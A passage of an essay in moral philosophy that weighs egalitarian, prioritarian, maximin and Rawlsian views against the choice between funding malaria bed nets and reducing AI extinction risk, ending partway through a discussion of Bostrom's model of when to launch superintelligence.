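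Some egalitarian views have less plausible implications when the background population is large. One such view multiplies each person's well-being by a weight that shrinks by a constant factor with each step up from the worst-off person. Tarsney and Thomas show that if enough people in the background are slightly better off than someone with an excellent life, adding that person can be so bad on this view that no number of even better lives makes up for it. They regard this as a strong reason to reject the view.

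### Huemer's argument against equality and priority

In *Against Equality and Priority*, Huemer (2012) argues that neither equality nor priority matters in itself. He compares three possible worlds. The last column adds up the square roots of everyone's well-being, as a prioritarian might.

| World | Who lives in it | Total well-being | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million people at 101 | 101 million | 10.0 million |
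| A+ | the same people at 102, and another million at 1 | 103 million | 11.1 million |
| B | the 2 million people of A+, all at 50 | 100 million | 14.1 million |

Huemer argues that A+ is better than A because the first million people are better off and the second million have lives worth living. He also argues that A is better than B because it has a higher total and a higher average, and neither world contains any inequality. If "better than" is transitive, A+ must be better than B. But A+ and B contain the same people, and moving from A+ to B is the sort of change that egalitarians and prioritarians favour, because the worse-off gain 49 units while the better-off lose 52.

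*Egalitarianism Is False* revives this argument and responds to a possible objection. Someone might set a critical level for new lives, so that adding people at 1 is no improvement. The essay replies that we can put the extra people just above that level. (The other numbers may then have to rise as well.) It also suggests that we sympathize with equality because we are used to money and other goods having diminishing returns, and that we wrongly expect the same of well-being itself.

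Egalitarians who deny that A+ is better than A have to prefer a world without the worse-off people, although those people would be glad to be alive. Egalitarians who follow Parfit ignore inequalities with people who would otherwise not exist. They can accept that A+ is better than A and that A is better than B, but they will still think B is better than A+, because the same people live in both. This makes their ranking circular, so to keep it they would have to reject transitivity. Temkin does so, partly on egalitarian grounds, but most people would be very reluctant to.

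Prioritarians have a better reply, which is to deny that A is better than B, as total prioritarians already do. Their ranking is consistent, with B first, A+ second and A last. Huemer objects that this reply uses the disputed view to reject a premise that seems plausible on its own, and he lists eight theories about the value of populations that support the premise or are compatible with it. But none of those theories gives extra weight to the worse-off, so their agreement is weak evidence against a view that does. It also isn't absurd to prefer two million people with decent lives to one million whose lives are about twice as good.

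However, the reply makes it easier to conclude that enough lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller number of excellent ones, which many people find repugnant. For this prioritarian, a little over 10 million people at level 1 are enough to outweigh world A, whereas a utilitarian needs more than 101 million. Someone could avoid that result by adding a critical level, but a high enough level makes A+ worse than A, and they would then reject Huemer's first premise.

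A donor who accepts Huemer's argument can still favour the poor because of diminishing marginal utility, and still has reason to prevent extinction if future lives would be good. A donor who gives the prioritarian reply has even more reason to care about how many people live. In Huemer's example, doubling the number of people makes up for halving their well-being, and a future with many people at a decent level can be better than one with fewer people who are much better off.

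## Risks that kill everyone together and risks that fall on a few

Malaria kills children in particular places year after year, while most of the world faces almost no danger from it. An extinction caused by AI would kill everyone at once. Egalitarians may care about this difference even when the expected number of deaths is the same, because people who die of malaria end up worse off than those who survive, whereas an extinction would leave no survivors. How much the difference matters depends on whether we measure inequality by people's chances or by what actually happens to them.

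### One expected death, arranged in four ways

Suppose Ann and Bob will each have 100 units of lifetime well-being if they survive and 25 if they die now. Stefánsson's *Catastrophic Risk* compares four options for such a pair, all with one expected death.

- A: a coin decides which of them dies.
- B: a coin decides whether both die or neither does.
- C: Ann dies for certain.
- D: Ann and Bob each face a separate coin toss, so there is a 1-in-4 chance that both die.

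In the table, as before, the prioritarians use the square root and the egalitarians subtract half the gap from the total. Scores can be compared only within a row.

| View | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 125 | 125 | 125 | 125 |
| Ex post prioritarian | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Ex ante prioritarian | 15.8 | 15.8 | 15 | 15.8 |
| Ex post egalitarian | 87.5 | 125 | 87.5 | 106.25 |
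| Ex ante egalitarian | 125 | 125 | 87.5 | 125 |

An ex ante view starts with each person's prospects. Ann and Bob both have an expected well-being of 62.5 in A, B and D, but in C Ann has 25 and Bob has 100. Ex ante egalitarians and prioritarians therefore rank C last and the other three options equally.

An ex post view scores each possible final distribution, then averages the scores, weighted by probability. Option B leaves Ann and Bob equal however the coin lands, while A always leaves one at 25 and the other at 100. The ex post egalitarian therefore prefers B to A and is indifferent between A and C.

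The ex post prioritarian is indifferent among all four options. This view adds up moral value person by person, so it doesn't matter whether two people die together or separately. Adler states the general rule that utilitarians and ex post prioritarians rank two policies equally if each person faces the same lottery over lifetime well-being under both.

Some prioritarians reject this indifference between A and B. Fleurbaey proposed in 2010 that we first find each outcome's "equally distributed equivalent", the level of well-being that would be just as good if everyone had it, and then average those levels. With the square root, the equivalent of one person at 25 and one at 100 is 56.25, which is A's score. B scores 62.5, so this kind of prioritarian agrees with the ex post egalitarian that B is better.

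### Equal chances or equal outcomes

The economist Peter Diamond gave the classic argument for the ex ante view in 1967. If one of two people must lose, tossing a coin seems fairer than picking one of them, but ex post views rank the two methods equally.

However, the coin's advantage disappears once it has landed. If it lands on Ann, her prospects are the same as in C, and an ex ante egalitarian then seems to have a reason to toss it again. Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* raises the related objection that ex ante views give moral significance to irrelevant information about who people are. Suppose a sealed envelope contains the name of the person who will die. Before we open it, Ann and Bob have equal chances as far as we know. When we read Ann's name, the situation becomes much less fair on the ex ante view, although nobody's fate has changed. Suikkanen thinks ex post views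 also give the wrong answer in some cases, and proposes counting both the harms people suffer and the risks they live with.

An egalitarian who values equal chances and equal outcomes would rank B first, then D, then A, then C. *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* (Keeney and Winkler, 1985) distinguishes these two kinds of equity as the fairness of the process and the fairness of the resulting deaths. *Equity Axioms for Public Risks* (Fishburn, 1984) examines six conditions that might define equity for two people facing a public hazard, and works out which of them are compatible.

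### Keeney's conflict between equity and avoiding catastrophe

None of the views in the table ranks A above B, but many people would, because B might kill everyone. Austria held two days of national mourning after a train accident at Kaprun killed 155 people, although road accidents killed several times as many that year. Stefánsson uses this contrast to ask whether deaths are worse when they happen together.

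The decision analyst Ralph Keeney defined this attitude precisely in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980). By his definition, one risk is more catastrophic than another if it has the same expected number of deaths but a smaller chance of killing more people. A one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths is therefore more catastrophic than one certain death.

Keeney proved that a preference for equal risks conflicts with aversion to catastrophe. Let u(k) be the value of an outcome in which k people die. Someone who prefers separate coin tosses for Ann and Bob (D) to certain death for Ann (C) must hold that

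¼u(0) + ½u(1) + ¼u(2) > u(1),

which simplifies to

½u(0) + ½u(2) > u(1).

In other words, a coin toss between no deaths and two deaths is better than one certain death. Anyone averse to catastrophe thinks the certain death is better.

This proof assumes that people's risks are independent. When they are, making two people's risks more equal also raises the chance that both die. If Ann has a 90 percent risk of dying and Bob a 10 percent risk, the chance that both die is 9 percent. If each has a 50 percent risk, it is 25 percent.

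Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich argue in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (2018) that this assumption limits the result's relevance to real catastrophes. They extend the result to dependent risks and derive the conditions under which more equity and more correlation make a situation more catastrophic.

The case of Ann and Bob shows why correlation matters. If each person's risk is one half and q is the chance that both die, the chance that exactly one dies is 1 − 2q. The value of q is zero in A, ¼ in D and ½ in B. As q rises, an unequal outcome becomes less likely and a double death more likely, so someone who wants equal outcomes has to accept a greater risk of catastrophe. Someone who wants only equal chances can avoid this conflict by choosing A, which gives Ann and Bob the same risk and rules out a double death. Keeney's formula gives no credit for A's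 equal chances, because it assigns the value u(1) to both A and C, where exactly one person dies.

Bovens and Fleurbaey (2012), in *Evaluating Life or Death Prospects*, study choices in which each person either lives or dies. They begin with two people and independent risks, then extend their results to larger groups and dependent risks. They find more ways to respect ex ante and ex post aims together than there are when well-being can take many levels. In that more general setting, a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi leads to utilitarianism if individuals and society all maximize expected utility and society respects everyone's prospects. Bovens (2015), in *Evaluating risky prospects*, notes that a utilitarian ranking ignores four kinds of concern about how risks are distributed. He proposes letting the analyst choose the concerns that fit the case.

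### How much the pattern of risk favours bed nets

Human extinction caused by AI is like B, while malaria lies somewhere between A and C. Nobody knows in advance which children in the Congo malaria will kill, but children there face a far higher risk than children elsewhere, about 1 in 24 before age five on GiveWell's figures.

For an ex post egalitarian, the pattern of risk gives some reason to prioritize malaria. Tarsney and Thomas's egalitarian formula gives inequality a weight of α. If everyone is otherwise equally well off, which is unrealistic, the formula makes one certain death 1 + 2α times as bad as a 1-in-8-billion chance that everyone dies, because the person who dies alone ends up worse off than everyone else. For the egalitarian in the table, α is ¼, so the ratio is 1.5. A falls 112.5 short of the best possible score of 200, which is 1.5 times B's shortfall of 75.

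With that α, AI work would have to lower the chance of extinction by 1 in 80,000, rather than 1 in 120,000, to match the $276 million grant for nets. Since α must stay below ½, the required reduction is always smaller than 1 in 60,000. A donor who has already given this egalitarian weight to the worst-off shouldn't apply it again, because that would count it twice.

Ex ante egalitarians also have a reason to favour the nets. Nets narrow the gap between Congolese children's chances of survival and other people's, while work against extinction reduces everyone's risk equally.

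However, this has little effect on an ex ante prioritarian's weights. The two-year-old in the earlier example will have 240 units of well-being in a full life and 8 units if death comes now. A 1-in-24 risk of death now lowers the child's expected well-being from 240 to about 230. A small gain for this child then counts for only 4 percent more at γ = 1 than if the child were safe, and 9 percent more at γ = 2. Differences in lifetime prospects have a much larger effect. At γ = 1, the same gain counts for about 3.5 times as much as it would for someone who can expect 800 units.

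The ex ante weight becomes large once we know which child is ill. A sick two-year-old with a 90 percent chance of dying has an expected well-being of about 31. At γ = 1, a small improvement in this child's chances counts about seven times as much as the same improvement for a healthy Congolese child. A donor who follows the ex ante view might therefore fund treatment for sick children even if nets would save more lives. Suikkanen's objection about identity then matters in practice, because a diagnosis can change which program looks better without changing how many children either would save.

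### Later generations and aversion to catastrophe

Extinction also prevents all later people from existing. Parfit made this point in 1984 by comparing peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the greater difference between peace and the first war. Parfit believed that the difference between the two wars was much greater, because killing the last 1 percent would end human history.

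If 10¹⁵ people are still to come, extinction would prevent 125,000 future lives for each person it kills. Counting even a thousandth of those lives as a loss would outweigh the egalitarian's factor of less than two. A donor with a person-affecting view may not count them at all, and then whether a risk kills everyone together or falls on a few can still decide a close comparison.

Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, discusses an argument that would weaken the case for preventing extinction. Perhaps we should be cautious on other people's behalf when we don't know how much risk they would accept. Future people might face serious risks if humanity survives, so this caution would count against bringing about a future in which they live.

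Another reply is that we may reasonably be averse to catastrophe even if we set aside later generations. Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982) tested people's attitudes in *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk*, and most people showed catastrophe aversion rather than a preference for equal risks, at least for the choices in the study. This makes it harder to treat the egalitarian preference as common sense, though it doesn't settle which attitude is right.

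Some good reasons to avoid catastrophes concern the people left behind. In Stefánsson's example, Ann and Bob are the only doctors in a remote village that would struggle to attract new ones. If the villagers lose 30 units of well-being when both doctors die and nothing when only one does, even a utilitarian prefers A to B, by 15 units. Ties between people can favour a shared fate instead. If the survivor in A would also lose 20 units from grief, this outweighs the villagers' expected loss in B, and the utilitarian prefers B by 5 units. Neither consideration applies to extinction, which leaves no one to grieve or need a doctor. A special aversion to extinction must therefore come from concern for later generations or from the belief that deaths are worse when they happen together.

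Even a slight aversion of this second kind can outweigh the egalitarian's preference. Suppose the badness of k deaths grows as k^1.06 instead of in proportion to k. A 1-in-120,000 chance of extinction is then twice as bad as 67,000 certain deaths. A stronger aversion is harder to defend. If the exponent is 1.5, the same chance is as bad as 3.3 million certain deaths, so a donor would have to let up to that many people die to remove it.

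Stefánsson also cites a proof by the philosopher Martin Peterson that giving special treatment to any outcome worse than some threshold violates principles even weaker than those of expected utility theory. Keeney's version avoids this problem, because an expected utility maximizer can count each further death as worse than the one before. But Keeney's version requires precise probabilities, and Stefánsson points out that even the experts are guessing at the probability of extinction from AI.

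### Whether a crisis should raise or lower priority

If AI endangers all of humanity, some donors may think that priority for the worst-off has to wait, while others may think it matters even more. Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026) show in *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* how either attitude can be part of a consistent ranking.

Hospitals often treat the sickest patients first in normal times but, when overwhelmed, favour those most likely to survive. After Hurricane Katrina cut off a New Orleans hospital in 2005, its staff began the evacuation with patients who could walk and ended with the critically ill. Governments have sometimes put the worst-off first in a crisis. When the Asian financial crisis hit Indonesia in 1997, the government gave scholarships to the poorest students and grants to schools in the poorest districts.

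For the hospital pattern, Echenique and colleagues use a formula in which social welfare is

v = (1 − ρ) × average level + ρ × lowest level.

Here ρ (rho) is the weight on the worst-off person, and it rises with v. In the simplest version, ρ equals v, which gives

v = average / (1 + average − lowest).

Suppose one patient has an 80 percent chance of survival and another has 40 percent. Their welfare score is 0.5, the same as if both had a 50 percent chance. If all these chances are halved, the unequal pair, now at 40 and 20 percent, scores about 0.27, better than the 0.25 for two patients at 25 percent. The planner now prefers the unequal pair because its higher average matters more when everyone's chances are lower.

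A rule that switches abruptly in a crisis can contradict itself. Suppose a hospital maximizes average survival when welfare is below 40 percent and otherwise helps the worst-off patient. It has one ventilator, which doubles a patient's chance of survival, and two patients, with chances of 10 and 50 percent. If it follows the crisis rule and treats the stronger patient, average survival is 55 percent, which isn't a crisis. If it follows the normal rule and treats the weaker one, the lowest chance is 20 percent, which is a crisis. Following either rule therefore creates a situation where the other should apply. Letting the weight change gradually, as in the formula, avoids this problem.

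Echenique and colleagues also describe rankings that give the worst-off more priority as welfare falls. We might prefer two people to earn $50,000 each rather than $95,000 and $25,000, to keep anyone from falling close to poverty. If every income doubled, we might prefer the unequal outcome, $190,000 and $50,000, to $100,000 each. They cite a 2025 study that found people become less averse to inequality as their income rises.

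A donor who prefers the hospital pattern still has to decide whether the danger from AI already counts as a crisis. The model ranks distributions of well-being but doesn't cover risk, so the donor also has to choose an ex ante or ex post view. On the ex post view, welfare stays high in every future without a catastrophe, and the worst-off keep their priority in those futures. On the ex ante view, a 10 percent chance of extinction lowers expected welfare by about a tenth, which would reduce that priority only modestly. Under the opposite pattern, priority would be strongest in a future where people survive under a hostile AI or a repressive regime, which gives the donor more reason to work on preventing such futures.

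## Maximin and Rawls's principles

Maximin over outcomes means choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Maximin over persons means choosing the option that leaves the worst-off person or group as well off as possible.

Both rules are well known largely because of the American philosopher John Rawls, although he gave each a narrow role in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). When applied strictly to a choice between bed nets and AI safety, they produce some strange results that Rawls's own theory avoids.

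### The worst outcome of each grant

Greaves and MacAskill claim in their 2019 draft that maximin over outcomes supports longtermism in cases where we have little basis for assigning probabilities, though they reject the rule even there. They argue that whatever we do, the worst possible outcome is one in which most of the long-run future is terrible, so under maximin, avoiding such outcomes is all that matters.

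However, AI safety grants usually make a catastrophe less likely without making it impossible. Maximin ignores probabilities, so it gives no credit for this.

| Grant | Extinction happens anyway | Humanity survives |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | Everyone dies, and the grant has helped nobody | Children still die of malaria |
| Bed nets | Everyone dies, but about 67,000 children have lived longer first | About 67,000 fewer people die of malaria |

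The worst outcome of either grant is extinction, but the nets do some good before then. If everyone dies in 2035, the nets will have given 67,000 children nine extra years each, or about 600,000 years of life in total. Strict maximin therefore ranks the nets first, and would do so even if the AI work cut the chance of extinction from 10 percent to 1 percent.

The ranking can reverse if the worst outcome is bad survival. A child saved by the nets might then grow up in a world where life is worse than nothing, which would make that outcome even worse. Under this rule, giving cash to adults, who could enjoy it before the catastrophe, would be better than either nets or AI work. In both cases, the ranking depends on side effects, regardless of how likely the catastrophe is.

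Greaves and MacAskill's claim would hold for a project that made the worst outcomes impossible. Building a refuge where some people might survive isn't enough, because in the worst outcome the refuge fails too.

### When Rawls thought maximin reasonable

John Harsanyi gave the best-known objection to maximin over outcomes in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975). He imagines that you live in New York and have two job offers, a tedious, badly paid one there and an excellent one in Chicago. To take the Chicago job you have to fly, and the plane might crash. Maximin requires you to stay in New York, however unlikely a crash is and however much you want the Chicago job, and for the same reason it requires you never to cross a street.

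Harsanyi argues that maximin violates continuity, the requirement that a bad possibility should matter less and less as its probability falls towards zero. The usual alternative, maximizing expected utility, meets this requirement. Suppose that death is worth 0 to you, the New York job 60 and the Chicago job 90. Maximizing expected utility then means flying if the chance of a crash is below one in three. Harsanyi thinks that maximin is sensible only where it leads to roughly the same choices as maximizing expected utility.

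Rawls agreed that maximin is not a good general rule. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, quotes three conditions that Rawls thought made it reasonable, especially in combination:

- We cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes, or can do so only very unreliably.
- We care very little about anything we could gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes that we could hardly accept.

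The donor's choice meets at most one of these conditions. Probabilities of AI catastrophe are unreliable, but a donor who gives up the nets loses a great deal, and neither grant guarantees an acceptable minimum, because a catastrophe remains possible either way. A government that can ban a dangerous AI system is closer to Rawls's case, if the ban would work and the system's benefits are small.

### Gardiner's and Sunstein's restricted versions

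In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner turned Rawls's conditions into a principle for environmental policy, the Rawlsian Core Precautionary Principle. Where the conditions hold, we should take precautions against the worst case. In his example, one option brings either $100 or being shot, and the other brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If we know nothing about the probabilities, the extra $50 isn't worth the risk of being shot. Gardiner also requires the threat to be realistic, so we needn't guard against every imaginable disaster.

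Gardiner thought that climate change and genetically modified crops both met the conditions. Sunstein, a legal scholar, says the crop example now looks badly out of date. This is a reason for caution about the principle, because a threat can seem realistic when we know little about it and then turn out to be small.

Sunstein defends part of the case for maximin. Some economists object that only an infinitely risk-averse person would follow the rule, but he replies that the objection assumes we have probabilities, and sometimes we don't. His example is the chance that AI will do horrific harm within 50 years. He doubts that anyone has a basis for choosing between 10, 20, 40 and 60 percent.

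Sunstein worries mainly about what we give up by taking precautions. Gardiner's principle is trivially right when avoiding a possible catastrophe means giving up almost nothing. If it means giving up a lot, we no longer "care very little" about the loss, so the principle doesn't apply. Sunstein says that eliminating the worst cases of AI would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. His earlier essay *Maximin* calls possible gains of this kind "miracles" and suggests that they may mirror worst-case scenarios.

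Sunstein therefore asks how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much we lose by avoiding it. Suppose one option's outcomes range from −5 to 10, and another's from −6 to 15. Maximin selects the first. That makes sense if the drop from −5 to −6 is serious, but not if we would hardly notice it and the difference between 10 and 15 is large.

When we can put bounds on the unknown quantity, Sunstein recommends a break-even analysis instead of maximin. For a donor who counts only present lives, the $276 million grant for nets does as much good as reducing extinction risk by 1 in 120,000. If the same money spent on AI work would reduce the risk by between 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 10,000, the AI work is better across the whole range, and the donor doesn't need maximin. If the reduction could be anything from zero to 1 in 10,000, a donor who plans for the lowest figure will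 buy nets. The case for AI work therefore needs some assurance that the work is effective, as well as a belief that AI is dangerous.

Rawls's reasoning may also not fit real policy. *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change* (Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter, 2024) points out that Rawls set up a choice between two well-defined options, made by a single representative person who would live with the result. Climate policy has many decision-makers, and nobody knows in detail how to run a whole economy without emissions. Strict rules in one country may drive polluting industries to another, and some measures against climate change may carry catastrophic risks of their own. Strict AI rules could also carry such risks if they moved development to a less careful country.

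*On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (Stefánsson, 2018) shows more generally that two plausible versions of the principle are hard to combine with any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods. This should worry a donor who wants to fund both AI safety and bed nets, because funding both means accepting such a trade-off.

### Who is worst off if humanity ends

Maximin over persons ranks outcomes by the well-being of the worst-off person in each, and extinction changes which people an outcome includes. Take the rich 40-year-old, the poor 20-year-old and the two-year-old from the earlier examples. If humanity dies out now, they will have had 400, 80 and 8 units of well-being. If it survives, they will reach 800, 240 and 240, and other people will be born after them. The table shows how the rankings under maximin and leximin depend on those later people. Leximin breaks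 ties by comparing the next-worst-off person.

| Later people if humanity survives | Lowest level with survival | Lowest level with extinction | Maximin prefers | Leximin prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All have at least 240 | 240 | 8 | survival | survival |
| One dies at two with 8, the rest have at least 240 | 8 | 8 | neither | survival |
| Two die at two with 8, the rest have at least 240 | 8 | 8 | neither | extinction |
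| One has −100, the rest have at least 240 | −100 | 8 | extinction | extinction |

Maximin opposes extinction in the first row because the two-year-old would otherwise have had a full life. But that row describes a future in which nobody ever again dies in early childhood or lives badly. The third row is more realistic. An extinction would kill every newborn alive at the time, but if humanity survived and even a small share of babies kept dying soon after birth, their deaths would eventually outnumber the newborn deaths in the extinction. The fourth row applies if even one future life is worse than any in the extinction, and over a long future there would almost certainly be many. Adding billions of excellent lives would not change any of these results.

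We could avoid them by applying maximin only to people who exist in both outcomes. The rule would then oppose extinction for the sake of the two-year-old. But it would give no weight to later generations, including people who might live under a permanent tyranny.

Strict maximin over persons also gives little support to bed nets. Unless donors can prevent every early death, some child will still die with almost no lifetime well-being, and the lowest level will stay the same. If we count everyone who has ever lived, the worst-off person probably died long ago, and no choice now can raise the minimum. Leximin supports bed nets better, since they leave fewer people at the bottom. It would put saving even one of the worst-off children ahead of any amount of cash for poor adults, who are better off over their whole lives.

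Harsanyi objects to the rule even when the population is fixed. In one of his examples, a doctor has enough antibiotic for one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, while the other has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months. A doctor who always helps the worse-off patient has to treat the one with cancer and let the other die. Rawls replied in 1974 that he had meant his principle only for the main institutions of a society, not for choices such as which patient a doctor should treat.

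### The original position and the difference principle

Rawls derived his principles from a thought experiment called the original position, in which people choose the rules for their own society. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains that they choose behind a "veil of ignorance". They know general facts about economics, psychology and other sciences, but not their own characteristics or place in society and history.

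Harsanyi had used the same device in the 1950s, before Rawls, and reached a utilitarian result. He reasoned that someone with an equal chance of being anybody would choose the society with the highest average well-being. In the table of four outcomes at the start, W gives three people 4, 36 and 169 units, and Z gives them 36, 36 and 49. Harsanyi's chooser would pick W, because its average is about 70 and Z's is about 40. Someone who follows maximin would pick Z, because the least they could end up with is 36 units in Z but only 4 in W. For someone behind the veil, the worst outcome is to turn out to be the worst-off person, which is how Rawls gets from maximin over outcomes to something like maximin over persons.

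Rawls's conditions for maximin fit the choice of principles behind the veil of ignorance much better than they fit the donor's choice. People behind the veil don't know the probabilities, and Rawls argued that his principles would secure a decent minimum for everyone, whereas utilitarianism might allow some people's basic liberties to be sacrificed for greater total welfare.

Rawls's principles are more complicated than maximin. Everyone must first have the same basic liberties, such as freedom of conscience and the right to vote. Positions of advantage must then be open to all under fair equality of opportunity. The difference principle comes last and permits inequalities of income and wealth only if they benefit the least advantaged group as much as possible. Because liberty comes first, a repressive regime that AI kept in power would be unjust even if it made the poor rich.

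The difference principle applies to constitutions, economic systems and the laws that uphold them. It requires a government to arrange taxes and property so that its own poorest citizens do as well as possible. It doesn't govern how people spend their own money, so a donor who funds AI safety instead of bed nets doesn't violate it.

### Just savings and the risk of extinction

If later generations will be richer, the difference principle implies that nobody should save for them, because saving takes from people who are worse off and gives to people who are better off. Rawls added a just savings principle to avoid this result. People in the original position don't know which generation they belong to, and they must choose a savings rule they would want all earlier generations to have followed.

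On Rawls's view, justice requires us to save only as much as later generations need to maintain just institutions. Mogensen, in *The good news about just saving*, contrasts this with a model by the economist Kenneth Arrow, in which the best policy sets aside at least two-thirds of all economic output for future people. Arrow himself thought this would put an unacceptable strain on the present generation. *Jane English on Rawls and duties to future generations* describes a different solution, proposed by the philosopher Jane English. She would have only the best-off members of each generation save, for the benefit of the worst-off in later ones. They would first do what they can for the worst-off of their own time, so relieving present poverty would come before saving for the future.

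Rawls never discussed existential risk, but Porter and Gibbons argue in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty* that people in the original position would care about it a great deal, because no generation would want earlier ones to have followed principles that endangered its existence. Rawls also accepted that people's basic needs must be met before the other principles can do them any good, and extinction would make meeting those needs impossible. Porter and Gibbons count permanent oppression as an existential catastrophe too, because it would destroy people's ability to develop a sense of justice and pursue their own idea of a good life.

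One objection is that extinction wrongs no later generation, because none will exist. Porter and Gibbons reply that duties to the future come from the nature of a society that continues over time, and are not owed to particular future individuals. This explains why we shouldn't leave our successors in danger, but less clearly why we would have a duty to have successors. They also cite Toby Ord's estimate of a 1-in-6 chance of existential catastrophe within a century, and argue that no generation facing anything near that risk would accept principles that hindered its own protection. This second argument avoids the difficulty because, like Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit test, it relies only on the interests of people who exist anyway.

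Rawls's veil of ignorance supports work on AI less firmly than work on nuclear war or pandemics, because people behind the veil may rely only on well-established, uncontroversial facts. Porter and Gibbons say that asteroids, nuclear war and engineered pandemics meet this standard, but they list misaligned AI among the risks whose status is still in dispute.

Porter and Gibbons also think that ignorant or irrational voters and short election cycles make democracies bad at handling remote and complicated dangers. They conclude that people in the original position would have some reason to drop the requirement of equal voting rights and let societies experiment with other systems, as long as those systems protected every other liberty. They don't claim that this reason is decisive, or that they know of a better system. Their case is weakest for risks from AI, because one of the dangers is that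 a small group holds power permanently, and equal votes are a protection against that.

### Duties to poor societies

*A Theory of Justice* left international justice aside, and Rawls turned to the subject only late in his career, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls (1921—2002)* notes. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he rejected a global difference principle. He argued instead that rich societies have a duty to assist "burdened" societies, whose history, culture or lack of resources prevents them from maintaining just or at least decent institutions. The duty ends once a burdened society can manage its own affairs, even if that society is still much poorer than others. Rawls compared this duty to just savings, which also has a target and a cut-off point.

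Rawls defended the cut-off with an example of two countries that start out equally rich. One industrializes and saves, while the other prefers a slower, pastoral life. Decades later, the first is twice as wealthy. Rawls thought it would be wrong to tax the first to benefit the second, because both chose freely. He believed that a country's prosperity depends mostly on its political culture and institutions, and hardly at all on its natural resources.

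Charles Beitz had already argued in *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979) that the difference principle should apply to the whole world, because trade and investment join countries in a single system of cooperation, much like the economy of one society. The least advantaged group would then be the world's poorest people. Beitz also argued that, even without trade, people who didn't know which country they would live in would agree to share the benefits of natural resources, since nobody deserves to be born in a country that is rich in them.

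Thomas Pogge, a former student of Rawls, also defended a global original position in *Realizing Rawls* (1989). His later book *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002) relies on a less demanding premise, that we should not harm people. International rules allow whoever holds power in a country to sell its resources and borrow in its name. Pogge argues that this rewards coups and keeps corrupt rulers in office, and that the rich countries that uphold the rules share responsibility for the resulting poverty. He proposed a levy on natural resource use that would raise about 1 percent of the world's income for the poor, which was then some $300 billion a year.

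The Congo's poverty despite its mineral wealth fits both accounts. Rawls would look first at the country's institutions, and Pogge at the foreign buyers and lenders who deal with whoever controls those institutions.

### What governments and donors should do

Barrett and Schmidt observe in *Longtermist political philosophy* that most writing about longtermism concerns individuals deciding where to give. Rawls wrote mainly about institutions, so the same principle can bind a government but barely constrain a private donor.

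| Principle | A rich country's government should | A private donor |
|---|---|---|
| Difference principle, within one society | arrange the economy to benefit its own least advantaged citizens | may give to any cause |
| Just savings | preserve just institutions for later generations and protect them from catastrophe | can fund protection that governments neglect |
| Duty of assistance | help burdened societies until their institutions are decent | can support the same aim |
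| Beitz's global difference principle | reform trade, taxes and aid to benefit the world's poorest | can press for reform and help the poorest meanwhile |
| Pogge's duty not to harm | change the harmful rules and compensate their victims | may owe part of a gift as compensation |

Rawls also thought that individuals have duties to help people in danger and to help establish just institutions, when they can do so without too much sacrifice. Providing bed nets clearly falls under the first duty. Work on AI risk may fall under both, since it aims to protect lives and to prevent a permanent tyranny. But Rawls gave no formula for weighing a certain danger to a few against a small danger to everyone, so a donor who accepts his theory still needs a way to rank the two.

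Pogge's view can settle the ranking only for donors who owe the poor compensation. On that view, they should pay it before making gifts, however much good AI safety work would do. A donor whose fortune comes from building risky AI systems may have a similar duty to make those systems safe, because the people they endanger include the poor.

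## Whether priority to the poor favours faster AI development

Advanced AI might do more for the poor than any aid program, by curing diseases and making goods cheap. People who are old, ill or badly off today are the most likely to die before that happens. Giving priority to the worst-off could therefore be a reason to build AI faster, even at a higher risk of catastrophe.

### Bostrom's case for an early launch

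In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when developers should launch superintelligence, or AI that far surpasses human abilities, if only the interests of people alive today count. He compares humanity to a heart patient considering a risky operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and without a medical breakthrough everyone else alive today will eventually die too.

In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If the launch succeeds, they have 1,400 years left, because medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Launching now rather than never raises life expectancy when the risk of failure, x, satisfies

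(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means any risk below 97 percent. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

Developers could also wait while researchers make the system safer, though people would die in the meantime. Write m₀ for the yearly death rate before the launch, m₁ for the rate after a successful one, and r for the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. Bostrom's equations imply that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

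(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

If the risk falls by 10 percent of its current level each year, delay is worthwhile only until the risk reaches 19 percent. The best delay is about nine years if the risk starts at 50 percent, and there should be no delay if it starts below 19 percent. Delays are longest when the risk is high and safety work makes slow but useful progress. A short wait is enough when progress is very fast, and waiting gains too little when it is very slow.

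### The poor, the old and the sick

Bostrom argues that priority for the worse-off makes the best launch date even earlier, because people with hard lives have less to lose from a catastrophe and more to gain from abundance. Many old and sick people would also die while waiting for the risk to fall.

Under his formula, someone with 15 years left should want a launch once the risk has fallen to 38 percent, which takes two and a half years instead of nine in the example above. Giving more weight to this person's interests makes the best launch date for everyone earlier.

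People in poor countries have fewer years left to live, on average, than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger. Their youth therefore does not seem to be a reason for them to prefer waiting for AI. Bostrom points out that life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries, though the gap in average remaining years is considerably smaller.

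Priority also requires a view about how length of life affects who is worse off. Bostrom considers four.

| What makes someone better off | Who gets extra weight | Effect on the best launch date |
|---|---|---|
| More years left | the old and the sick | earlier |
| More years already lived | the young | pulls towards later |
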